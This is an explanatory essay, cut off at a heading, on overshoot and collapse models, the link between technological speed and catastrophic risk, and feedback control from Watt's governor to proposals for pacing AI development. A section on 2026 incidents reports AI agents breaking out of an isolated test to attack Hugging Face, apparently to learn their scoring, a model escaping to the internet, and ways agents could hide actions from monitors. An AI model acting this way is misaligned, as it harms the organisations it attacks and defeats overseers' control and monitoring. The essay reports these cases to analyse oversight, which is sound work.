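Overshoot turns into collapse when it damages the resource itself. In the 1980s, scientists overestimated the stock of cod off Newfoundland, partly because trawlers could still find the remaining shoals and make good catches. By the time Canada closed the fishery in 1992, the stock had fallen to about 1% of its earlier size. The closure lasted until 2024.

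*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and three colleagues at MIT, applied this reasoning to the whole world. Their computer model, World3, tracks population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, industry grows by reinvesting part of its output. As the best ores and fuels run out, companies must put more of their capital into extraction, which leaves less to reinvest. Eventually investment no longer replaces the machinery that wears out, and industry shrinks. Farms lose the fertiliser and fuel they depend on, so food production falls too. Population keeps rising for a while, because many people are young and family size changes slowly, and then falls as death rates rise. In another run, with twice the resources, industry grows larger and pollution causes the collapse instead.

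Gaya Herrington compared four World3 scenarios with recent data in *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021). The two best fits were a scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which declines moderately and then levels off. The scenarios differ little until growth stops, so a good fit so far doesn't show which is right. In *Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (2023), Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match the data. They still got overshoot and collapse, with somewhat higher and later peaks than in the 1972 projections, and placed the turning point between 2024 and 2030.

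Economists have objected from the start that World3 has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, recycle it or find a substitute. *Models of Doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex, showed that steady improvements in resource discovery, recycling and pollution control could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Meadows and her colleagues replied that such improvements take time and capital, which may not be available once a crisis has begun. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the improvements can come soon enough. Chemists warned in 1974, for example, that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals in 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering.

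Humanity may already be in overshoot. The Global Footprint Network estimates that people use what ecosystems provide, including their capacity to absorb carbon dioxide, more than 1.7 times as fast as it regenerates. Carbon dioxide accounts for over half of this use, so the overshoot depends heavily on how people produce energy as well as on population size. The estimate is rough. It could be too high, but it could also be too low because it leaves out damage such as soil erosion.

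Growth in World3 does not have to accelerate for any of this to happen. Ordinary exponential growth will overshoot if the response is slow enough.

### The rising cost of complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed a different mechanism in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, specialists, soldiers and roads, all of which require energy and labour. People adopt the most useful solutions first, so each further addition achieves less for the energy and labour it requires. Eventually the society has little in reserve for emergencies, and its members gain little by supporting it. Tainter defines collapse as a rapid, significant loss of complexity, which can leave some people better off.

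His best-known case is the western Roman Empire. At first, captured treasure paid for its conquests. Once the conquests ended, the empire had to pay for its army and long frontiers mainly from taxes on farming. Emperors paid for emergencies by reducing the silver in their coins, which were nearly pure under Augustus but less than 5% silver by about 270. Later emperors enlarged the army and the administration, and taxes became so heavy that some farmers abandoned their land.

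Suppose that complexity C brings a benefit of 20√C and a burden of C. The net benefit peaks at 100, when C is 100. Beyond that point, each addition increases the burden more than the benefit, and when C reaches 400 the net benefit is zero. A society that adds one unit of complexity a year gets from the peak to zero in 300 years, while one that adds ten units a year gets there in 30. Speed brings the damage sooner, but the amount of damage depends only on the level of complexity.

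Tainter's account is hard to test because it is hard to measure the benefit of adding one more Roman official. Returns can also diminish without becoming negative, as American incomes have kept growing despite falling research productivity. Tainter accepts that a new source of energy or a major innovation can sustain further complexity. Societies can simplify without disappearing. After losing its richest provinces in the seventh century, the Byzantine Empire simplified its army and administration and lasted another eight hundred years.

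In *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Day and Walter built a mathematical model in which population, technology and social infrastructure affect one another. Under some conditions, the population becomes trapped in a pattern of growth, fluctuation and collapse. They showed that the model can generate realistic histories, but many other models could too.

### Cities and ever faster innovation

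Luís Bettencourt, the physicist Geoffrey West and their colleagues offered a mechanism in which speed matters more directly. In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), they compared cities of different sizes and found that many of their properties follow a power law:

Y = Y₀ × N^β

Here N is a city's population and Y might be its total wages, patents or serious crimes. The exponent β is typically about 1.15 for these, so a city twice as large has about 11% more of them per person. β is about 0.8 for roads and cables, so the larger city needs about 13% less of them per person.

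They then supposed that a city uses its output for upkeep and growth. If output rises faster than population while upkeep rises in proportion to it, population follows the power-law growth equation with r above 1 and becomes infinite at a finite date. Since resources are finite, the city must stagnate or collapse before then unless a major innovation changes the conditions and restarts the process. But the restarted city is larger, so it has less time until the next crisis, and innovations must come faster and faster. If we ignore upkeep, the time until the next crisis is proportional to N^(1−β). If a city of one million has 100 years, one of ten million has 71 and one of a hundred million has 50.

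Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett applied this argument to whole planets in *Asymptotic Burnout and Homeostatic Awakening* (2022). They suggest that a global civilisation may behave like one enormous city. It would eventually need its next innovation sooner than anyone could produce it, and it would collapse. They call this asymptotic burnout. Alternatively, its members may see the danger and give up unlimited growth. They offer this as an explanation of why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations, though another possible explanation is that technological life is extremely rare.

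The evidence about cities also has problems. The exponents come from comparing different cities at about the same time, and a single city need not follow the same law as it grows. Other researchers have found that the exponents depend on where one draws a city's boundaries. New York also survived when its growth stopped. It had 7.9 million people in 1950 and about the same number in 1970. It lost a tenth of them in the next decade and nearly went bankrupt, then recovered to 8.8 million by 2020.

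Innovation may not be accelerating in the way the argument requires. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of American patents rose very rapidly until about 1860 and roughly exponentially after that. The number of distinct technology codes, which patent offices use to classify inventions, rose only linearly up to 1980. Patents are a poor measure of major innovations, but these figures don't show the cycles shrinking towards zero.

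Burnout also requires growth to continue while innovation falls behind. If innovation drives growth, a shortage of innovations will slow it, just as Ord's minimum generation time slows an intelligence explosion. A civilisation would burn out only if its demands kept rising after innovation had slowed, or if it could not maintain what it had already built, and either would be another case of overshoot.

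### Dangerous inventions

Technology can also destroy a society directly. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann argued that the world had lost an important safety margin. Since the eighteenth century, people had absorbed the tensions of industrial progress by spreading over a larger area and forming larger political units. By the 1940s, inventions could affect the whole Earth, and there was nowhere left to expand.

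He argued that human reactions and habits set the pace of most activities, so faster technology had mainly allowed people to do larger things in the same time. Nations had become too small for the weapons available, just as Manhattan would have been too small to survive a war fought with the weapons of 1900. A minor invention in nuclear weaponry might now decide a conflict before the other side could develop a defence. This is another case of a delayed response, but here an enemy can exploit the delay.

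Von Neumann thought the danger was inherent in useful technology. Methods for improving the climate, for example, could also serve as weapons. He doubted that people could separate harmful techniques from useful ones for more than a few years, and he saw no general cure. The question was whether people could adjust quickly enough, and his most hopeful answer was that they had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

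He expected the crisis to develop far beyond earlier patterns by 1980. Nuclear arsenals did grow enormously, but his forecasts of almost free energy and climate control have not come true. The world has also avoided nuclear war for more than seventy years, which is stronger evidence against a very high risk than against a moderate one. If the risk had been 5% a year since 1955, the chance of avoiding nuclear war this long would have been about 3%. If it had been 0.5% a year, the chance would have been about 70%.

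In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (technologies that do both good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but in 1933 nobody knew that they would. If anyone could have made a nuclear weapon by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass, Bostrom argues, civilisation might not have survived the discovery.

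His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless people greatly improve their ability to prevent dangerous acts and to cooperate globally. Nobody knows whether the urn contains any black balls, or how many. Some inventions, such as vaccines, also make others less dangerous.

In the urn model, the danger comes from drawing a ball, so drawing ten balls in a day is no more dangerous than drawing them over a century, unless people could use the extra time to prepare.

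### An economy that explodes or collapses

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, studied the history of economic growth in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He examined estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BC to 2019, and found that the larger the economy became, the faster it tended to grow. He concluded that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is inherently unstable, and that the future could bring an explosion, an implosion or a mixture of both.

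His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), uses an equation that can be written informally as:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ allows for steady gains or losses, such as equipment wearing out. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the feedback term by 46%. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars. In one of twenty simulated histories, output became infinite before 3000 BC, while in others it was still finite in AD 5000.

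Starting from actual output in 2019, the equation gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, give or take 16 years. The estimated probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, so collapse is almost impossible under the equation that fits history.

Standard growth models include natural resources, labour, capital and technology, and the economy can reinvest in most of these. Roodman's warning about collapse comes from the additional assumption that natural resources also respond to economic activity. In a draft of the technical paper, he explained that output then no longer becomes infinite. Growth can use up or damage something essential, so explosive growth can lead to collapse. World3 has the same idea. The historical record of world output contains no global collapse of this kind, so it can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

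The instability comes partly from the form of the equation. Suppose there are no shocks and the growth rate is 2% × y^0.55 − 2%. When y is 1, growth and wear cancel. An economy that starts 10% above this level grows faster and faster and explodes after about 270 years. One that starts 10% below it shrinks, eventually by nearly 2% a year. Growing faster would make the economy safer in this example, because growth takes it further from the level at which it would start to shrink.

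Roodman points out that economists get steady growth by assuming that some factor outside the model, such as population or technology, grows at a steady rate. If every factor depends on the others, steady growth almost never occurs. He therefore considers acceleration easier to explain than the constant growth of the past two centuries. Population growth in the United States, an obvious candidate for the steady outside factor, fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed fairly constant.

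World growth since 1990, however, has been slower and steadier than his equation implies. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that acceleration ended because the link between prosperity and population growth broke around 1880. Growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. Roodman replies that a century or two of steady growth could be a temporary departure from a much longer trend. That is possible, but the equation's fit is mainly evidence about past acceleration. Whether one predicts explosion or collapse depends on what one assumes about resources and feedback.

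### Whether going faster raises the total risk

Suppose that technology has to double ten times, either in 50 years or in 10. The effect of speed on the total risk of catastrophe depends on where the risk comes from, as these illustrative figures show:

| Source of risk | Ten doublings in 50 years | Ten doublings in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for each doubling | 18% | 18% |
| 0.5% for each year | 22% | 5% |
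| 0.5% a year at the slower pace, rising with the square of speed | 22% | 74% |

If each doubling carries a fixed risk, like a ball drawn from the urn, the pace doesn't change the total risk. A faster pace lowers the total if the risk is fixed per year, because people spend less time in danger. In the last row, going five times as fast raises the yearly risk 25-fold, to 12.5%, but shortens the journey only fivefold, so the total risk rises.

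Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put this in general form. They studied catastrophes that would cause human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. If the yearly risk is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ, then, since the time needed is proportional to 1 ÷ speed:

total risk ∝ speed^(ζ−1)

The formula gives the accumulated hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small. Going faster lowers this hazard if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. In the table, ζ is 0 for a risk per year, 1 for a risk per doubling and 2 for the square law.

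*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses Bostrom's names for the two simpler kinds of risk. State hazard comes from having a dangerous technology, and step hazard comes from moving to a new one. Nuclear arsenals are a state hazard because they could cause a catastrophe in any year, even if research stopped. Slowing down prolongs exposure to state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might fall at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

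A temporary halt may therefore only delay the danger. In a model from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), if science pauses for one period, civilisation faces the same dangerous stage one period later. A permanent halt avoids all later step hazards, but if any state hazard remains, catastrophe becomes certain in the long run.

Speed can also bring safety sooner by making people richer. As incomes rise, people value extra consumption less and survival more, so they will give up more for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner weighs consumption against risk, and the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, a path economists call a Kuznets curve. In their simulation, the present risk is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

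The planner's response can even make speed safer when the yearly risk rises steeply with it. Faster progress makes this year more dangerous, so the planner spends more on safety this year. For a brief acceleration after safety spending has begun, the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to:

1 + β ÷ (γ − 1)

Here β measures how strongly risk falls when people give up consumption, and γ, which is above 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The simulation sets β to 2 and γ to 1.5, which gives a threshold of 5. But this assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like that, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

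A real society faces several kinds of risk at once. Suppose that existing dangers add 0.5% a year, each doubling adds 2%, and speed itself adds 2% a year at one doubling a year, with this last risk rising with the square of speed. Ten doublings then carry a total risk of about 39% at one doubling every five years, 33% at one every two years, 36% at one a year and 46% at two a year. Of these four paces, one doubling every two years is the safest. Similarly, a passage from a later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), says that the growth rate with the lowest risk may be finite, but is above zero if there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that this rate "may easily be high".

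### When speed stops helping

The argument for speed depends on society eventually becoming safe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by advanced AI in which nobody reduces the risk of extinction, and faster growth makes the risk rise sooner. If the yearly risk rises by 0.1 percentage points with each doubling, ten doublings carry a total risk of about 5% when they take 10 years and 22% when they take 50. But if the faster society stops there and faces a risk of 1% a year for the next 40 years, its total risk over the 50 years is about 36%. Going slowly would therefore be safer unless the faster society could use its head start to reduce the risk.

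Safety may also improve with time instead of with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly risk after t years is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)². With every other constant set to 1, the chance of survival is 37% if technology stays at its starting level and 14% if it grows as the square root of 1 + t. If it grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, survival is impossible. In this case slowing technology down helps, because it leaves more time for safety measures to improve.

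Gan applies this reasoning to AI. In his scenario, based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. A company that delays to do safety research, then follows the same development path, can reduce the risk to 8%. But the reduction would be small if safety research is unproductive, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

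Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reverse their result. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, one reader objected that fear of a rival can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they become. A government may sensibly accept a small risk of global catastrophe to avoid being conquered, even though every country would be safer if none did.

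The engine comparison needs a stronger assumption than any of these models of wealth and policy. It assumes that the same amount of progress does more damage when it happens in less time, even after people have responded. If people don't respond, this requires ζ to be above 1.

A fixed delay could produce such a square law. Suppose people introduce a hundred technologies and need five years to find and correct the dangers of each. If they introduce two a year, about ten are uncorrected at any time, compared with about 50 if they introduce ten a year. If each technology is dangerous only by itself, the total exposure is the same at either pace, because every technology spends five years uncorrected. But if the danger comes from pairs of technologies that interact badly, there are 45 possible pairs at the slower pace and 1,225 at the faster one. The faster society has 27 times as many dangerous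 pairs for a fifth as long, so its total exposure is roughly five times as great.

If people could also correct the dangers five times as fast, there would again be only ten uncorrected technologies and 45 pairs, and the total exposure would be a fifth of that at the slower pace. The most important assumption is therefore that people's responses do not speed up with the technology. Whether this holds varies by danger. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s took about four years to develop, while the first Covid-19 vaccines took less than one. The agreement to protect the ozone layer came 13 years after the first scientific warning, and faster computers might not have helped governments agree sooner.

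## Whether an accelerating process can be controlled

Engineers faced the problem of slow responses when steam engines began to drive machinery. An engine speeds up when its load falls, and somebody had to notice this and adjust the steam. In 1788 the Scottish engineer James Watt began using the centrifugal governor, which adjusted the steam automatically as the engine's speed changed. *Out of Control*, Kevin Kelly's book about self-regulating machines, traces the governor to a regulator that the miller Thomas Mead had invented for windmills.

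### How Watt's governor works

1. The engine turns an upright spindle, from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms.
2. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise.
3. The rising arms slide a sleeve along the spindle, and a lever attached to the sleeve partly closes the steam valve.
4. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows down.
5. If it becomes too slow, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

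In the simplest design, the balls hang a vertical distance of g/ω² below the hinge, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. This distance is about 25 cm at 60 rpm and about 20.5 cm at 66 rpm, so a 10% rise in speed lifts the balls by more than 4 cm, enough to work a valve.

Kelly writes that a steam engine without a governor would have exploded in its inventors' faces. But people had built almost 600 steam engines by the time Watt patented his first in 1769, according to the engineer John Lienhard's 1994 talk *I sell here, Sir, what all the world desires to have--POWER*. Many pumped water out of mines, and they ran slowly enough for an attendant to keep up.

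The governor can also make an engine's speed swing up and down. The balls take time to move, the linkage sticks a little, and steam that has already passed the valve keeps pushing, so the correction depends on the speed a moment ago. Suppose an engine runs 10 rpm too fast, and each correction takes full effect before the governor responds again. If each correction is half the error, the error shrinks to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 rpm. If each is one and a half times the error, the engine runs 5 rpm too slow, then 2.5 too fast, and gradually settles. If each is two and a half times the error, the engine runs 15 rpm too slow, then 22.5 too fast, and the swings keep growing.

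A longer delay has much the same effect as a stronger correction. The valve stays partly closed after the speed has returned to normal, so the engine slows too much, and then the valve stays open too long. Engineers call this oscillation "hunting". By the late 1860s Britain had about 75,000 governors, and hunting was a common complaint.

### What Maxwell established

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell analysed the problem mathematically in *On Governors* (1868). He first distinguished two devices that had shared a name. A moderator, such as Watt's, resists a change of speed in proportion to the change, so it never quite cancels the change. In the earlier example, an engine running at 200 radians per second lost its load, which left a surplus torque of 200 newton-metres. If a moderator removes 20 newton-metres for every radian per second above that speed, the engine settles at 210 radians per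 second.

A true governor, in Maxwell's sense, keeps increasing the resistance as long as the engine runs too fast, so the engine can settle only at its normal speed. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation explains his work using a modern equivalent, the cruise control in a car.

Maxwell then asked what happens to a small disturbance. It can grow steadily, die away steadily, swing more and more widely, or swing less and less. The governor is acceptable only if the disturbance dies away, either steadily or in shrinking swings. Maxwell described the disturbance as a sum of terms e^(nt), where t is time and the values of n are the solutions of an equation for the machine and its governor. The motion is stable only if every n is negative or, if complex, has a negative real part.

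He worked this out fully for a governor designed by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. When Jenkin's machine ran too fast, friction turned a loose wheel that tightened a brake. A weight hanging in thick liquid pulled the wheel back, and the liquid damped its movement. Maxwell's condition for stability can be written as:

Y × (F/M + Y/B) > G

Here G is how much the brake tightens as the wheel turns, Y is the drag of the liquid, and F is how strongly excess speed turns the wheel. M and B are the moments of inertia of the machine and the wheel. If F, M and B all equal 1, a drag of 1 allows a brake strength of up to 2, and a drag of 2 allows up to 6. With no drag, the left side is zero, and even the weakest brake makes the swings grow.

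As the theory predicts, Jenkin's machine corrected errors faster as its users strengthened the control, until the governor began what Maxwell called "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell remarked that inventors usually overlooked such motions because they thought only about how the device was supposed to act. For a more complicated pair of governors, he found necessary conditions for stability but could not show that they were sufficient. Edward Routh solved the general problem in the 1870s.

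### How long a delay growth allows

A steam engine with a steady load does not run away by itself. The harder case is a deviation that grows unless someone corrects it. In the simplest model, x is the size of the deviation, it grows at a rate p, and a correction of strength k responds to its size a time τ earlier:

dx/dt = p × x(now) − k × x(τ ago)

The correction must be at least as strong as the growth to keep even a constant deviation from getting larger. Suppose the two are equally strong (k = p) and the deviation is rising by v a month. The correction misses what has built up during the delay τ, about vτ, and growth on that amount adds about pτv a month to the deviation. The rise therefore dies away if pτ is below 1 and speeds up if pτ is above 1.

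A stronger correction doesn't remove this limit, because it causes swings. To find the strongest correction that works, we can use Maxwell's method and look for a swing that neither grows nor shrinks. Let θ be the part of one full swing, measured as an angle in radians, that passes during the delay. The equation then gives:

tan θ = θ ÷ (pτ), and strongest correction = p ÷ cos θ

For angles below a quarter-turn, tan θ is always larger than θ, so a solution exists only if pτ is below 1. If pτ is 1 or more, no strength of correction works. Since a quantity growing at rate p doubles in a time of ln 2 ÷ p, the delay must be shorter than 1 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44, doubling times. That limit is 5.8 months if the deviation doubles every four months, and about 35 months if it doubles every two years.

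Long before the limit, a delay reduces the room for error. The table gives the range of corrections that work when the deviation doubles every four months:

| Delay | Correction strength, as a multiple of the growth rate |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 to 8.4 |
| 2 months | 1 to 3.9 |
| 4 months | 1 to 1.7 |
| 5 months | 1 to 1.2 |
| 6 months | None |

With a delay of one month, a controller can misjudge the right strength of correction by a factor of several and still succeed, but if the delay is five months, even a correction 25% stronger than the growth causes widening swings.

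This model illustrates the problem of delay, but it isn't based on measurements of society. The four-month doubling comes from the length of tasks that AI systems complete in tests, and nobody has shown that the danger from AI doubles at the same pace. People also don't respond in proportion to a danger, and may ignore it for years and then ban a technology outright.

A controller that responds to how fast the deviation is changing, as well as to its size, can handle a longer delay than the model allows. The limit is 2 ÷ p, where p is the deviation's growth rate, or 11.5 months if the deviation doubles every four months. A controller with a perfect forecast could in principle handle any delay, because it would respond to the deviation's future size. In practice, any error in the forecast grows along with the deviation.

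A brake of limited strength can control an accelerating process only if it is applied early enough. Suppose a deviation doubles every four months, and the strongest available brake removes 10 units a month. The brake can hold a deviation of up to about 58 units, because growth adds 10 units a month at that level. Without braking, a deviation that starts at 10 units passes this point after about ten months, and the brake can no longer stop it. Similarly, cutting off the air to a runaway diesel engine takes little precision but must be done in time.

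### Brakes on technology

Technology has no single governor, but several things slow it. Scarcity does so without anyone deciding to use it, because a company that can't get chips or electricity can't train a bigger model. Scarcity also raises the price of chips, which makes every AI project more expensive. But high prices reward people who build new chip factories, so this constraint weakens after a few years.

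Prices can also swing back and forth. When pork is expensive, many farmers breed more pigs, which reach the market together about a year later. The price falls, farmers cut back, and the cycle starts again. A more serious weakness is that prices reflect scarcity, but they reflect danger only if someone has to pay for the harm, so a dangerous product can be cheap and sell very well.

Researchers sometimes stop work voluntarily. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Scientists generally did so until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules and most of the work resumed. But the pause came when few laboratories could do the experiments, governments paid for most of them, and nobody was yet selling products.

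Public resistance can be stronger, but it is less closely related to danger. Complaints about sonic booms helped persuade the United States to ban civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. Opposition to nuclear power stopped or slowed construction in several countries, although coal causes far more deaths per unit of electricity.

Regulation can target the danger directly, but it takes time to write. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Something that doubles every four months would double nearly ten times in that period. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

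An existing agency with the power to act can be much quicker. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash but more than four months after the first. Most of the delay came from working out that the aircraft had a common fault, and a faster grounding procedure would not have removed that.

### Breaches and pauses at OpenAI

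In 2026 AI developers had to use their controls over AI systems. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be in an isolated cybersecurity test. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test scored them.

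Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

The pause did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before resuming training on 1 October. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model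 training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (The Tribune) quotes the company's conclusion that no agent had found an easy route to the internet that also hid its activity from OpenAI's monitors.

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This slowed releases only briefly. By Thanksgiving week the company had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*.

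These responses were fast by the standard of the delay model. OpenAI took about a week to trace the July attack and five weeks to announce a pause, compared with a limit of 5.8 months. But the delay runs from the start of a problem, and some problems went unnoticed for longer. OpenAI began a review after the July attack and, as a result, informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In October the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

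Unlike a governor, a pause stops progress for a while and then lets it resume at the old rate. With a doubling time of four months, an 11-day pause means forgoing about 6% growth, and a six-week pause about 27%. Whether a pause helps depends on what people repair during it.

### Proposals to slow the field

People inside the industry proposed a more lasting brake. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026 and signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

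In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies to slow their progress so that work on preventing risks could catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well.

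Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but they did not all mean the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test.

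Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the Associated Press quoted Trump describing it as a promise to "self-police".

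At the end of November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his view that stopping development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable". UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved to safety and security work and more than 100 other employees were following. It also reports that smaller-scale research continued.

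Amodei also proposed slowing the feedback loop itself. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Control rods work because a reactor's chain reaction grows slowly enough for them to adjust it. Less than 1% of the neutrons released by splitting uranium appear late, after about 13 seconds on average. If all the neutrons were released immediately and each generation were 0.1% larger than the last, the reactor's power could grow 2.7-fold every tenth of a second. With the late neutrons, the same growth takes about a minute. A waiting period similarly gives people longer to respond by lengthening Ord's generation time.

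If capability doubles with each new model and each model takes four months, the doubling time is four months and the longest workable delay is 5.8 months. A 14-day wait for each model would lengthen these to about 4.5 and 6.4 months. A 90-day wait would lengthen them to seven and about ten months. The effect would be smaller in practice, because developers could keep working with older models and their own staff during the wait.

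### Whether the whole field can slow down

Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that a leading developer can postpone training and releases without going out of business, though both gave something up to do so. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, although sceptical of Anthropic, reports Amodei's statement that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

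The same article explains why outsiders can't easily count the latest delay as evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to begin. Its filing for a stock-market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in such a document carry legal risks, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Embedded evaluators could check the dates of future pauses if companies let them publish what they find.

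Competition limits how much any one company can slow AI progress by pausing. Suppose the leader pauses for six weeks while a rival one month behind keeps going. The rival catches up after a month and moves ahead, so the pause delays the best available AI by only a month. If the rival is one week behind, the delay is only a week. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

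A company that slows down may also slow its rivals, because they learn from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy methods and learn from American models. The article concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead, though limits on computing power would shrink it. Delaying public releases would shrink the lead less, but would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

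Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices. But Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to stay in front also encourages others to race.

Racing drivers accept a similar restriction when officials wave a yellow flag, which forbids overtaking while there is danger on the track. Siegler (2026) made this comparison in August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, but noted that it fails because the flag applies to every driver, whereas AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

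An agreement would need a measure of speed that every company accepts. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be, and that training a model to reason can make it more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore keep to the limit while its models became more capable.

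Amodei now argues that only a law can make every company comply. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that the regulator would become a single point of failure, and that the largest companies, with their many lawyers, would end up writing the rules. The aviation example suggests that legislative delay is another difficulty. An agency can act within days once it has legal powers and recognises a danger, but it must first wait for the law, and at the beginning of December the American speed limit was still a proposal.

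## How far the engine comparison holds

Whether technology needs a brake depends on what would happen without one. A runaway engine may burst if nobody stops it, but this is evidence about technology only if technology resembles the engine in the relevant way.

### What makes an analogy good

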